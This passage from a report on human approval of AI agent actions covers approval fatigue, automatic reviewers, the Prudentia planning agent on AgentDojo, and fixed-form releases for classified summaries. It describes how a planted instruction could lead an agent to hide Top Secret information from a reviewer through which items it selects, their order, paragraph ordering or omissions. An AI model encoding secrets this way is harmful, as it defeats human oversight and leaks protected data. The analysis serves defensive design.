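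This is the best direct evidence that people approve agents' requests without much thought, but it probably overstates the problem. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who clicked fastest may have reached the most prompts. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for replacing manual approval. Even so, a clearly dangerous command is much easier to recognize than a summary that subtly reveals a secret.

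The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, which suggests that many of the more experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This works for code because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but it would work badly for classified text because nobody can undo the release of a summary once Secret readers have read it.

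In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In the design it first described, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it read, so neither can mislead the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer may therefore be unable to tell where data came from. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for code, but the data's origin is the main thing to check in a downgrade. Anthropic also writes that the reviewer is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

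### Planning to ask less often

An agent can also reduce fatigue by planning its work so that fewer steps need approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES, the system that hides untrusted text from the planning model. They argue that earlier tests were unfair to label checks. Those tests counted a task as failed if the checks blocked a step, but let the unprotected agent act freely, even though in real use it would have stopped to ask a person.

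They therefore count the questions. If v is the number of tool calls in a task that break the label policy, and would each need a person's approval, then:

- the approval load is the sum of v over all the tasks the agent completes
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks the agent completes with v ≤ k

If an agent completes one task with no approvals, completes another with two, and fails a third task, its approval load is 2. Its TCR@0 is one third and its TCR@2 is two thirds.

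Prudentia differs from FIDES in three main ways. It tells the planning model its own context label and each tool's policy, so the model can predict which calls will need approval. Before opening a hidden variable, the model must justify doing so and list the calls it intends to make next. The model can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted document, which marks it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

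Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the results were:

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The figure of 17 follows from the reported 2.9-fold reduction relative to the first agent. With o4-mini, Prudentia improved on FIDES by more, needing 19.2 approvals instead of 36.8, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text.

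No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals from records of the agents' runs and assumed that a person would approve the harmless calls and stop the attacks. The results show how many questions a person would face, but not how well they would answer. Each answer also matters more when there are fewer questions. If the to-do email hides a malicious instruction and the user endorses it anyway, the agent may carry out that instruction with no further check. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which assumes that people tire as prompts accumulate, leads to the similar conclusion that fewer prompts help only if those that remain are the important ones.

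A bigger gap for classified work is that the AgentDojo policy, like FlowSH's policy for office tasks, restricts where an agent may send data only after the agent has read something untrusted. A strict secrecy rule would require approval for every release to a lower level. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting Prudentia ask the user to lower the confidentiality label on a piece of data, but decided against it. They argue that a person should approve each call separately because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

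Planning could still prevent labels from rising unnecessarily. An agent that can see its own label could finish the Secret summary before it opens the HARBOR file, so nobody would have to approve a downgrade.

### What a reviewer can see in a summary

A reviewer can read a pasted paragraph in full and compare it with the original. For a summary, the reviewer can look for codewords, names and figures that belong at a higher level, and check that each sentence has a source in a Secret file. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the data's labels and origin in the approval prompt, because an attacker can't alter the labels. They leave the design of these prompts to future work.

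None of these checks covers what the agent chose to include. Suppose an agent has read a Secret guide to 20 ports and a Top Secret LANTERN list of the five that an air force plans to strike. It writes a summary for Secret readers that describes those five ports, in the order of the planned strikes. Every sentence comes from the Secret guide, so a reviewer who checks them one by one finds nothing wrong. Yet there are 1,860,480 ways to choose five ports out of 20 and put them in order, so a summary that matches the strike plan contains nearly 21 bits of information about a Top Secret document.

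Omission can reveal a secret too. If the summary covers 19 of the 20 ports, a careful reader will wonder about the missing one.

A planted instruction could cause the agent to encode a secret in the order of its paragraphs. Twenty paragraphs can be arranged in 20! ways, enough to encode about 61 bits, or seven characters at eight bits each. The reviewer would see 20 accurate paragraphs in no apparent order.

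The reviewer would detect the strike plan in the summary only if they had read the LANTERN list and thought to compare the two. In general, reviewers can judge what an agent selected or left out only if they know what it had to choose from. At 250 words a minute, a 300-word summary takes just over a minute to read, but fifty files of 2,000 words each take nearly seven hours, and a reviewer who reads them all might as well write the summary.

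The reviewer could ask the agent why it chose those five ports, but the answer would be more text from the same model. Anthropic withholds such explanations from its automatic reviewer because they might be persuasive and wrong. An analyst's choice of which paragraph to paste may also reflect something secret, but the analyst at least has a chance of knowing why that paragraph seemed important.

### Human judgment or a fixed form

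The main argument for human release is that nobody can list every harmful disclosure in advance. A person may know that an ally has just changed sides, or notice that several harmless facts together reveal a plan. Rules written earlier can't account for this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) makes the related point that a permission a user sets in advance may not fit a later context, citing Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents.

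However, the reviewer may have stopped reading carefully, and even a careful reviewer can't see what influenced the text. Waiting for approval also gives people a reason to look for workarounds. Users of coding agents often switch the approval dialog off. An agency can forbid its staff to do that, but it can't easily stop them from clicking OK without reading.

The alternative is to have the agent fill in a form that ordinary code can check. For example, a port report might allow one of 20 port names, one of four conditions (open, damaged, closed or unknown) and one of the next 30 dates. The code rejects anything else. This allows 20 × 4 × 30 = 2,400 possible reports, so each carries at most about 11 bits, whatever the model has read and whoever has tampered with it. The code checks the thousandth report the same way as the first. If the agent must also file a report for every port, in alphabetical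 order, it can't reveal anything by choosing which ports to report or in what order. Radiant Mercury, the Navy's guard, relied on fixed formats in the 1990s.

Like any limit on bits, a form can still let out an important secret, since one port name and one date could be the whole strike plan. At one report a minute, 11 bits per report add up to about 2,000 characters a day, so the code would also have to limit the number of reports. And most analysis doesn't fit on a form, because readers want to know why a port is closed and how certain the analyst is.

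For routine facts, a person can approve the form and its permitted sources once, then let the code handle each report. A person has to approve each release of free text, but if most releases use forms, that person may have time to read the free text.

For free text, it may be better to ask for approval before the agent reads anything. Some agents already show the user a plan to approve instead of asking about every step. If the plan for a Secret summary lists four Secret files and the LANTERN strike list, the reviewer can remove the strike list, and the summary then needs no downgrade. Judging five file names is easier than judging everything the finished summary might imply. However, an agent, like an analyst, often has to open some files to find out which ones it needs.
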